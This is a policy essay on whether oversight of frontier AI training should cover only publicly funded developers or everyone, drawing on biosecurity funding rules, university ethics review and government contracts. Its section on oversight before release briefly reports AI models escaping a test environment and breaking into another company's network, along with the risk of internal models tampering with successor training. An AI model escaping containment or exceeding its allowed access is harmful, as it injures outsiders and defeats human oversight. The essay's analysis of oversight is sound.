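# Which developers should oversight of frontier AI training cover: those who take public money, or all of them?

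## Funding conditions and licences: two ways to decide who is overseen

Oversight of frontier AI training is supervision, by a government or someone acting for it, of how developers build the most capable AI models. Supervision of finished products begins later, when a developer wants to sell or publish something. A government that wants to oversee training has to decide which developers to cover. It can attach duties to the money, contracts and computing time it provides, so that only developers who accept that support have the duties. Or it can require everyone who trains such models to have a licence. The choice matters a good deal because private companies spending private capital build nearly all of the most capable models.

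### What a frontier training run is

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest of its time. Like other modern AI models, it is a neural network. Training runs the model on examples and adjusts its weights when it makes mistakes. The developer ends up owning these weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output.

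The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and test it repeatedly until it does what they want. They then build a product around the model and deploy it, inside the company or outside. Pre-training uses most of the chips, but recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing time to answer.

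Developers and lawmakers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). The largest run in the databases of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, is Grok 4's, at roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, or 25 times as many. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Runs have also been getting longer. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach about nine months around 2027, and sees economic reasons to keep them from going beyond that.

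Few organisations can pay for frontier training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. To estimate who uses the world's AI chips, Epoch AI picked five of the top frontier developers in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. In 2024, Belfield thought that no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise enough money for the largest future runs, and concluded that regulating frontier training means regulating the biggest technology companies and their partners.

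### Why some people want oversight before release

Most product regulation begins at the point of sale. The argument for regulating AI earlier is that a model can cause harm while it is still inside the company.

One of these dangers is theft, because anyone who copies the file containing the weights has the model. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that a thief could train away the safety measures and use the model with none of the developer's safeguards. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, which is the level at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or its own insiders. That finding is now two years old. Delaney and colleagues also think that an unreleased model would be no easier for outsiders to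 steal than a released one whose weights the company keeps private. The danger of theft therefore begins when the weights exist, and a rule that applies at release comes too late for it.

Developers also use models internally, before or without releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it publicly, and did not plan to make it generally available. According to Delaney and colleagues, this period is risky because internal models often have access to the company's code, training systems and security controls, and some employees work with versions that lack the usual safety filters. An insider could misuse such a model, or the model could interfere with the training of its successors.

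Kwon and Casper (2026) also note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies use their best models to speed up their own research, so decisions made in private determine which models the public later gets, and when. Stix and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that governance of internal use appeared to be absent. Some laws have since begun to mention internal use, mostly by requiring companies to disclose how they manage the risk.

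Loss of control is the most serious worry and the most disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 the report's experts judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. Five months later OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one unreleased, had broken out of a test environment and into the network of another company, Hugging Face (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*). *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes escapes from internal testing at both companies. The Hugging Face break-in fell far short of a permanent loss of control, and OpenAI had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse hacking commands. But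 it harmed an outsider during a test and led to new calls for regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*).

Supporters of overseeing training admit that it is difficult, because nobody knows before a run exactly what the model will be able to do. Belfield notes that people often learn of a capability only after training, or even after deployment, which is why governments have resorted to using compute as a proxy for danger. At the start of a run, a regulator has only a plan, a budget and a forecast to examine, whereas at release it can test the model itself.

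### Two grounds for a duty

Funding-based oversight imposes duties on an actor as a condition of receiving public money, contracts, computing time or land. An actor that receives none of these has no such duties.

Under universal licensing, nobody may carry out an activity without official permission, whoever funds it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this approval regulation and models it on the US Federal Aviation Administration, Food and Drug Administration and Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A drug company has to show the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe before selling it, whether the research money came from a government grant or from shareholders.

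"Universal" oversight applies regardless of who pays for the training, but nearly all proposals restrict it to cases above a threshold of compute, spending, revenue or capability. Hardly anyone proposes that every student who trains a small model should need a permit. Belfield described 10^26 operations as the emerging standard in 2024, and expected governments to raise it over time so that it would cover only a few frontier systems.

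If one training run uses 5 × 10^26 operations and private money, and another uses 10^24 operations and a public grant, a rule tied to public funding binds only the smaller run, while a licensing rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations binds only the larger. Each rule therefore has a coverage gap, meaning the part of a risky activity that it does not bind. Whether a gap matters depends on how much of the danger lies inside it. If danger grows with compute, which is the assumption behind compute thresholds, missing the smaller run leaves little of the danger uncovered.

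### Who, what and when

People arguing about AI licensing often conflate three questions: who is covered, what they must do, and at what stage.

Funding conditions determine only who is covered, and they can carry any duty. A grant could require its holder to get approval for each training run, which would be stricter, for the few developers it reached, than a law that only required every large developer to publish a safety plan. A licensing rule covers everyone above the threshold and also sets their main duty, which is to obtain permission. Someone can support oversight of private companies without supporting licences, because a legislature could instead require every large developer to register, which means telling the authority who they are and what they do without needing its permission.

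Confusion about which stage a licence would cover is even more common. Belfield separates the stages. Companies would first notify the government of a planned frontier run, later submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually need approval before they start. Separately, regulators might decide whether a finished model may go on the market. Other writers are less definite. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early proposal whose authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It called for intervention throughout a model's life, but on licensing it referred to "the deployment and potentially the development" of frontier AI. A licence for deployment alone would not cover the training run, the security of the weights or the months of internal use before release.

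In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in the United States and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, called the result a "de facto" licensing scheme. That is a fair description of the controls on deployment, but the companies had already trained the models, which required no permission. The Frontier Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July, would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* in the newsletter Transformer. This power would still be weaker than a licence, because a developer could begin training without permission.

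### The contrast in early writing on AI risk

Both approaches appeared in writing on AI risk well before frontier models existed. That writing dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks.

Yampolskiy and Fox (2012) argued in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* that research towards AGI without careful safety design is unethical. They proposed review boards for AI, modelled on the institutional review boards in medicine that have examined university research on human subjects since the 1970s. They held that those boards had managed to regulate experiments despite criticism and limited powers of enforcement. For AI, experts would read each research proposal and decide whether it concerned narrow AI, such as mail sorting, or might lead to AGI. Work that might lead to AGI would face restrictions,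 from supervision to limits on funding to a complete ban.

*Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010) had already argued for the opposite course, in which the United States would pay for research into "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not harm people. McGinnis, a law professor, thought a ban or heavy regulation would fail because no treaty could be verified and states would not give up a military advantage. Even at home, a government could hardly enforce a ban, since AI research "can be done in a garage". McGinnis also thought the government knew too little to write detailed requirements for friendly AI research, or even to define the goal well enough to offer a prize. The paper therefore proposed a programme, small at first, in which panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose among proposals, as the National Institutes of Health do in medicine. The panels would favour proposals that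 combined progress with safeguards.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), contrasts the two proposals. The contrast is broadly right, though the original proposals do not fit the later debate neatly. Yampolskiy and Fox did not say whether their boards would bind private companies, and the boards they took as a model oversee universities. Their list of restrictions also includes limits on funding. Another proposal in the survey, by the American judge Richard Posner, comes closer to universal licensing. Under his proposed law, a federal board would review research projects in dangerous areas and could forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. McGinnis wanted to steer research by funding the right kind, which is different from supervising the recipients. A closer precursor of funding-based oversight is a 2015 proposal by Kaushal and Nolan,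 summarised in LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*. They feared that regulation would give a speed advantage to any project willing to evade it, and suggested government funding for AGI projects that met set criteria.

McGinnis's point about the garage has aged badly, because frontier training now needs a vast number of chips. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already remarked that advanced research tends to require investments large enough to notice. There are cheap methods for copying much of a strong model's ability into a smaller one, but they need the strong model first. The rise in costs also weakens McGinnis's own remedy, because a modest grant programme cannot pay for frontier training. It does not affect the point about rival states, and it leaves the point about ignorance largely intact, since Anderljung and colleagues, thirteen years later, still described some of the stricter safety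 practices they had in mind as nascent.

The main disagreement is over coverage. Sotala and Yampolskiy insist that making some advanced systems safe is not enough. A proposal also needs a way to make most or nearly all of them safe, or to prevent the rest from doing considerable harm. McGinnis would reply that publicly supported friendly AI could help contain the dangers from other kinds, as long as it kept a head start. Sotala and Yampolskiy generally support regulation, but they grant that it would have to be global, that lobbying might distort it, and that its best form is unclear.

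### Five example actors

The comparison uses five imaginary developers that differ in who pays for their work, where they are, and what they do with the finished model.

- Actor A is a university research group. It trains its models on computers that a government grant pays for, and its runs are far smaller than those of the leading companies.
- Actor B is a company with private capital only. Investors and customers supply all its money, it trains models at the frontier, and it has no government grants or contracts.
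- Actor C is a company of the same size and ambition as B, also built on private capital, but it has a contract to supply AI services to the defence ministry. The contract brings in a small part of its revenue and does not pay for its training runs.
- Actor D is a government laboratory. The state owns its computers and employs its staff, and some of its work is secret.
- Actor E is a foreign company. It trains its models abroad and then publishes the weights, so that anyone in the world can download and run them.

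Many real developers resemble Actor E, and most of them are Chinese. Transformer reports that Chinese developers tend to release their weights, at least for now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall weights after release and that users can remove the safeguards more easily. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking ability. A shortage of chips constrains companies of this kind. The head of DeepSeek told investors that training a frontier model would take 200,000 of Huawei's chips and that Huawei could supply 16,000.

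## How oversight attached to public funding works

In funding-based oversight, a public body attaches a condition to a benefit, and the applicant certifies that it meets the condition. In scientific research, a committee at the applicant's own institution often reviews the work, and the funder then does its own check before it pays. If the recipient breaks the condition or lied in the certification, the funder can stop the funding and refuse future applications.

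The most useful recent example comes from biology. In 2026 the United States used conditions on research funding to rewrite its rules for experiments that make viruses, bacteria and toxins more dangerous. The rules don't cover AI training, but they spell out every step of how funding is exchanged for oversight, including what happens to research that someone else funds.

### The July 2026 policy on dangerous biology

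The rules began in May 2025 with Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace a 2024 policy on risky research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

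The policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work on a biological agent that seeks, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making the agent spread more easily, helping it resist drugs and recreating an extinct pathogen. Work that could lead to one of them may still get funding, but only after an extra review to make sure it stays outside the ban.

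Recipients of federal grants or contracts in the life sciences must stay out of the prohibited class of research. Before applying, the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, must decide whether the work is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research and attest to the answer in writing. An official at the institution then certifies that the application is accurate and truthful.

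If the investigator thinks the work might qualify, the institution reviews it locally. The investigator and the institutional review entity, a committee that the institution sets up, analyse the risks and benefits before they submit the proposal. If the funder is interested, the investigator and the committee write a fuller assessment and a plan for keeping the experiments out of the prohibited class. The committee needs at least five members who know the science and have no conflict of interest with the research under review. The policy encourages institutions to add people from the local community but does not require it.

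The funding agency then reads the attestations for every proposal it is considering and looks for dangerous work that applicants failed to flag. It sends potentially dangerous proposals to a single review body that serves the whole government. The review body should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, and the agency then decides. The body is called an "independent third-party review body", but federal agencies set it up and its members include government officials, so it is independent mainly of the applicant. It may also randomly audit up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, in which researchers declared that their work was not of the dangerous kind. There is no minimum, so it could comply without auditing any.

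To make an attestation, the investigator has to predict what an experiment will produce, much as an AI developer would have to predict what a training run will produce. Because results can be surprising, the policy's duty continues during the research, and researchers who find that their work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must halt it immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours. A similar duty for AI training would partly make up for how little anyone knows at the start of a run, as long as the developer tested the model during training.

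If researchers or institutions break the rules, an agency can revoke their funding and bar them from federal life-sciences money for up to five years. It may treat a researcher's violation as the employer's own. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026) also warns institutions of possible liability under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Recipients must confirm that their compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, which makes it easier to treat a false attestation as fraud.

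None of this has a track record yet. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review entities. The executive order's suspension of potentially dangerous federally funded work stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the new reviews are in place.

### Research that someone else pays for

The policy treats privately funded research in two ways, depending on where it happens. An institution that takes federal life-sciences money must evaluate all its life-sciences research against the definitions, whoever pays. Once a year, it must report any dangerous or potentially dangerous work with other funding to its main federal funder. It does not have to stop that work, but the policy encourages it to prepare procedures for preventing dangerous research. The funding ban and the federal review apply only to projects the government pays for.

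Outsiders will probably learn little from these reports. The White House order called for a public source of information about such research, within the limits of national security and intellectual property. Under the July policy, funders treat reports on privately funded work as proprietary business information where appropriate.

An institution with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight. Declining may count against it when it later applies for federal grants or contracts, but this will matter little to a company that never plans to apply. In the policy's first footnote, the U.S. government says that stopping all such research by all American entities requires further legislation, and that an interagency working group will explore how to manage the privately funded part. Earlier U.S. policies on risky biology also left privately funded research uncovered.

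The policy also generally does not restrict AI models for biology. Someone who plans to make a computer-designed organism has to follow the rules, but purely computational work is not prohibited, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or institution on a list of concern. So a university could train such a model on a federal grant without breaking the ban. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of agencies will monitor this area instead.

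### Project, institution or supplier

A funder can apply its conditions to the funded project alone, to everything the recipient does, or to the companies the recipient buys from. This choice greatly affects how much frontier AI training the conditions don't cover.

A condition on the funded project alone is the easiest to justify, because the funder is only deciding how to spend its own money. The ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research is an example. Such a condition would not cover the training runs of Actor C, the company with a defence contract, because the contract does not pay for them.

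When a funding condition applies to a whole institution, it also covers work that the funder does not pay for. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, has used such a condition for decades. Every award requires the institution to follow NIH's guidelines on genetically modified material, and each institution has to register a biosafety committee. In August 2026, NIH proposed extending the guidelines to laboratory research with a much wider range of biological hazards (NIH, 2026). Each institution would also have to promise in writing to comply, and this assurance would need NIH's approval and last four years. A similar condition in a defence contract could cover all of C's training runs, and C would have to decide whether to accept the contract on those terms.

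A condition on suppliers can affect people who have no dealings with the government. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from specialist companies or print on benchtop machines. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, explains the policy. Anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy DNA and DNA printers only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

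The government had already tried a weaker version of the November policy. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes similar limits on where grant holders could buy synthetic nucleic acids, and the new policy adds verification and penalties.

Whether this protects anyone from a privately funded buyer depends on the suppliers. A company that sells to both publicly and privately funded customers may find it easier to screen everyone, but it does not have to. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hopes the policy will push companies to screen all their customers. Hopkins (2026) writes in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American market-access requirements could even spread screening to other countries, because foreign suppliers want to sell in the United States.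 NTI is less hopeful about suppliers with only private customers, because they have little reason to pay for screening and compete with companies that do.

In AI, the obvious supplier is the cloud company. A government could tell its grant holders to rent computing time only from providers that check all their customers. Actor B, which takes no public money, might then face checks through its provider. This would work only if the provider valued its publicly funded customers enough to check everyone, and it may not when its largest customers are frontier developers. A developer with its own data centres would avoid these checks.

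### Making AI grants wait for an ethics review

Stanford University has tried attaching oversight to funding for AI research. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) designed and ran the university's Ethics and Society Review, and they describe its first year in *ESR*. The money came from an institute inside the university, so it was not strictly public funding, but a government could use the same design.

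The designers wanted to cover research that existing review missed. Under federal rules, universities' institutional review boards, which protect human subjects, should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from research. A board may therefore decline to review an AI project that could harm society but has no human subjects. Most AI research at Stanford went ahead without review by such a board, so the designers looked for another point at which researchers needed something from the university, and chose funding.

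Applicants wrote a short statement, usually about a page long, on the risks their project posed to society and what they would do about them. The institute first judged the proposals on merit and picked the ones it wanted to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel, from fields including computer science, philosophy and medicine, then read each selected proposal and its statement. They could clear the project or ask the researchers to respond, and the institute released no money until this process was complete. The panel could recommend against a grant, but the institute made the final decision.

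One proposal was for AI tutors in schools. The panel asked whose data would train the tutors, whether they would displace teachers, and whether a system that learned to keep students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers committed to designing the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and to testing them with diverse groups. Researchers on another project, about sensing stress at work, promised to explain their privacy protections in every paper they published.

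The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and in the end it supported every project. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants and heard from 23 projects. Of those who answered, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

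The 58% is encouraging but weak evidence that the review made research safer, because it is self-reported, a third of the projects did not answer, and there was no comparison group. A few participants had applied to the programme because it had an ethics review, so they may have been unusually receptive. In interviews with researchers from 15 projects, only four people could name a concrete change they had made, although six more expected the review to shape work that was still at an early stage. The panel's written comments are better evidence. On 26 of the 35 small projects, panellists raised an ethical issue that the researchers had not mentioned.

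Researchers could also easily avoid the review. On whether it threatens academic freedom, Bernstein and colleagues answer that researchers can still pursue their work with other funding. That addresses the worry about freedom well, but it also means that a team could take a project the panel disliked to another funder.

The European Union does something similar on a far larger scale. Its research programme, Horizon Europe, runs from 2021 to 2027 and requires applicants to complete an ethics self-assessment that includes questions about AI. The European Commission, helped by outside experts, screens proposals for complex or serious issues and gives those that raise them a fuller assessment. The resulting requirements go into the grant agreement. The Commission can check on projects while they run, and must reject or end any that prove ethically unacceptable. Its guidance on AI covers matters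 such as human oversight, privacy, fairness and transparency. These rules apply only to the funded project, so a company that takes a Horizon grant for medical software doesn't have to give the programme an ethics assessment of a separate model that it trains with investors' money.

The Stanford panel and the Commission mostly ask how people might use a system and whom it might treat unfairly. Assessing the risk that someone steals the weights, or that an unreleased model breaks out of a test, would require reviewers with different skills, whom a funder could recruit.

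### What American law allows

The US Constitution lets Congress spend money for the general welfare, and the courts have long allowed it to attach conditions to that money. The leading case is South Dakota v. Dole (1987). A federal law withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota objected that Congress had no power to set a drinking age. The Supreme Court upheld the law without deciding whether it did, because Congress was only offering the states a reason to set the age themselves.

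The Court also listed limits. The spending has to serve the general welfare. The condition must be clear enough that the recipient knows what it is accepting, and it should relate to the purpose of the money. It may not require anything that the Constitution separately forbids. Finally, the pressure must not amount to compulsion, which was unlikely when a state stood to lose only 5 percent of its highway money.

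Dole was about states, which the Constitution protects from federal pressure in ways it does not protect companies. For a private AI developer, the more relevant limit comes from Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2013). Congress had offered money to organisations fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, on condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court held that this condition violated the free-speech rights of the American organisations that had sued. The government may define what its money is for but may not use it to control what recipients say outside the funded programme.

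The 2013 decision matters for conditions that cover a whole institution. If the defence ministry required C to secure the weights of all its models, it would be regulating what C does, and the decision would probably not prohibit that. If it required C to endorse the government's view of AI risk, the requirement would closely resemble the condition that the Court struck down. A duty to publish safety reports on privately funded models is harder to judge, because publishing is speech.

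An agency also needs authority from Congress for the conditions it sets. The July 2026 policy cites a provision of an existing appropriations act as well as the executive order. A funder that withdraws money may have to defend the decision in court. Between March and June 2025, NIH terminated more than 2,500 grants, and federal judges ordered some of the cuts reversed, according to *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* in Becker's Hospital Review.

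None of these cases prevents Congress from regulating private research directly, which it could probably do under its power over interstate commerce. The July policy's statement that a statute was necessary described the limits of what a president can do alone.

### The case for starting with public money

A government can attach conditions to funding without waiting for a new law, which is an advantage when legislation is slow. NTI wants Congress to extend DNA screening to every supplier, and bipartisan bills exist in both chambers, but as of November 2026 Congress had not passed one. Until it does, funding conditions provide partial coverage where there would otherwise be none.

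Funding conditions can also stop research very quickly, but their advantage in speed is much less clear when the aim is to supervise it. Two days after the executive order of May 2025, NIH announced that it would accept no new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. Building a system of review took much longer. The July policy came more than 14 months after the order, and the DNA policy came 15 months after its deadline.

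An administration can remove funding conditions that an earlier one set up without Congress. Institutions had prepared for the 2024 policy on risky research, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service notes that an executive order calling for its replacement came out on 5 May. An AI developer that expected the conditions on its funding to change with each president would have less reason to invest in meeting them.

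Local reviewers know the field and can talk to the researchers while the plans are still easy to change. One of the Stanford researchers said that the panel's concerns might have changed the project, but that they were about data collection, which had already finished. Review at the funding stage usually avoids this problem, whereas a regulator who sees only the finished model cannot. However, local reviewers work for an institution that wants the grant. The July policy guards against this with its conflict-of-interest rule and the federal review above the local one, though the rule covers members' ties to the research and not their employer's interest in the money.

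Finally, funders can shape how people work. The July policy requires institutions to train their researchers every year in recognising dangerous research. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) credits the agency's guidelines of nearly 50 years ago with establishing the biosafety framework for much of today's research. At Stanford, every surveyed researcher whom the panel had asked to respond said they would submit to the review again voluntarily, and technology companies had expressed interest in creating something similar. Researchers who learn such habits at a university may take them to a frontier company. Actor B could then gain staff who expect a safety review before a large training run, but its managers would be free to go ahead without one.

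## How much frontier AI training public money reaches

Conditions on research grants would miss almost all frontier training, because companies do nearly all of it without grant money. Conditions on government contracts, land and computing time would cover much more. The Pentagon alone has signed agreements with four of the leading American developers. In 2026, though, it used its position as a customer to demand fewer limits on AI rather than more oversight.

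### Who builds the models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey, counts 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies alone built 87 of them, companies and universities together built five, universities alone built one, and other organisations built two. If a government oversaw only the models that industry did not build alone, it would cover at most eight of the 95, or about 8%, leaving a coverage gap of about 92%.

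This figure is rough and probably too high for frontier training. The survey relies on a list that Epoch AI picks by hand, which can include models for historical importance or frequent citation as well as for leading performance. The survey also counts each model once, whatever its size, and the models with the most training compute come from industry. If each of the eight used 10^24 operations, and only ten of the industry models used 10^26 each, the eight would account for less than 1% of the compute.

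A count of large models alone looks even more one-sided. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025), a policy brief on European computing plans, counts 36 models that had passed 10^25 operations by October 2025. US laboratories trained 28 of them, Chinese laboratories six, and the French company Mistral two. Five developers accounted for 25 of the 36.

A developer's sector is also a poor guide to who paid for a model, because a university group may train one with a company's money and a company may hold a public grant. No single government could reach all eight models either. Tsinghua University in Beijing contributed to four notable models in 2025, and a condition on American grants would not normally bind it.

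### Who owns the computers

Governments have less influence over AI computing than they once did. According to Epoch AI, the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year, but private capacity grew 2.7-fold. In 2025, a developer that disliked the conditions on using a public supercomputer could look for time in the private sector, which had about four times as much capacity.

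Much of that capacity belongs to a few companies. Using separate data on chip ownership, Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data do not cover every chip, and the owners are not always the users, since developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power.

Public research budgets are small beside what frontier developers spend. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported about $52 billion of capital spending for 2024. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the academic AI research in the United States, was spending a little over $700 million a year on AI at about that time, out of a total budget of about $9 billion. Alphabet's figure includes offices and ordinary cloud computing, but no plausible correction for these would close a gap of about seventy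 to one. Company spending has also risen steeply since. A research agency therefore has little to offer that would persuade a frontier developer to accept a burdensome condition.

### Contracts

Governments buy AI as well as paying for research. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer.

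According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI produced 19 of the 95 notable models of 2025, Google 12, Anthropic seven and xAI five, a total of 43. Conditions on defence contracts and on all eight models from outside industry could have covered up to 51 models, or 54%. Most of the rest came from China and South Korea, where an American licensing law would not normally cover training either. On this measure, the coverage of funding conditions is much closer to that of a domestic licence than it appears from the 8% figure.

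The 54% depends on the generous assumption that each condition covers everything the company trains, not only the work under the contract.

### Computing time, land, loans and shares

Public computing time mostly goes to people who already receive public money. The National AI Research Resource pilot, which the National Science Foundation launched in 2024, gives American researchers access to computers and other resources from government agencies and companies. Its typical user is a group like Actor A.

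The EU has larger plans. It wants 19 "AI factories" for researchers and smaller companies, with up to 25,000 top-end chips each, and "gigafactories" for training frontier models, with at least 100,000 chips each. As of October 2025, it planned five gigafactories and a €20 billion fund to cover about a third of their capital costs. Xinhua reported that by November 2026 the plan was for seven, at a cost of about €30 billion.

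A gigafactory could include safety duties in its terms of use. But Sieker doubts that frontier developers would fill the sites, because Europe has only one leading AI laboratory, Mistral. Sieker recommends serving many smaller customers instead. The duties would then apply to Mistral, if it used a site, and to many companies that train nothing near the frontier. Mistral has used public computing before, and when it released its first model in 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy, for resources and help.

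Offering federal land could extend oversight to companies that want neither grants nor contracts. In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which offered federal sites to companies that wanted to build data centres for frontier AI. The companies would pay for construction and supply clean power. They would also have to meet security standards and help the government assess the national-security implications of the models they developed there. This came close to funding-based oversight of frontier training, and it could have covered Actor B, which still needs a site for its chips.

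President Trump revoked the order that July. The replacement, Executive Order 14318, still opens federal land to data centres but drops the duty to assess models. Even under the original order, a company could have avoided the conditions by building on private land. The government would also have needed staff to assess models. Its AI testing centre has about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, according to Gold's CNN report, *‘It feels like early COVID’*.

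Federal loans and share purchases have mostly gone to AI developers' suppliers. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Intel said the government would have no seat on its board and would vote with the board on most matters, so the stake gives the government little oversight even of Intel.

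Several states own part of a developer. France's public investment bank holds shares in Mistral, a state-backed fund from Abu Dhabi has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. Foreign states also back data centres. American companies will help run a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which Epoch AI classes as both public and private. These governments could set their own conditions. The main effect of their money for Washington is that developers can more easily do without American support.

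### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of the later dispute. The terms for military users were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract.

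In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing all lawful uses instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not address the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

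In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If the company refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and the Pentagon's partners. Or the Pentagon might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits on use, under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

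Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. That would have barred military suppliers from buying Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts. The Pentagon formalized the designation on 3 March under two statutes. The next day, the official who had written the main justification emailed Amodei that the two sides were very close to a deal.

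Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March while the case went on, and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was one. The statute also did not let Hegseth order contractors to boycott a company. Lin permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures, but the Pentagon may still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and choose another supplier.

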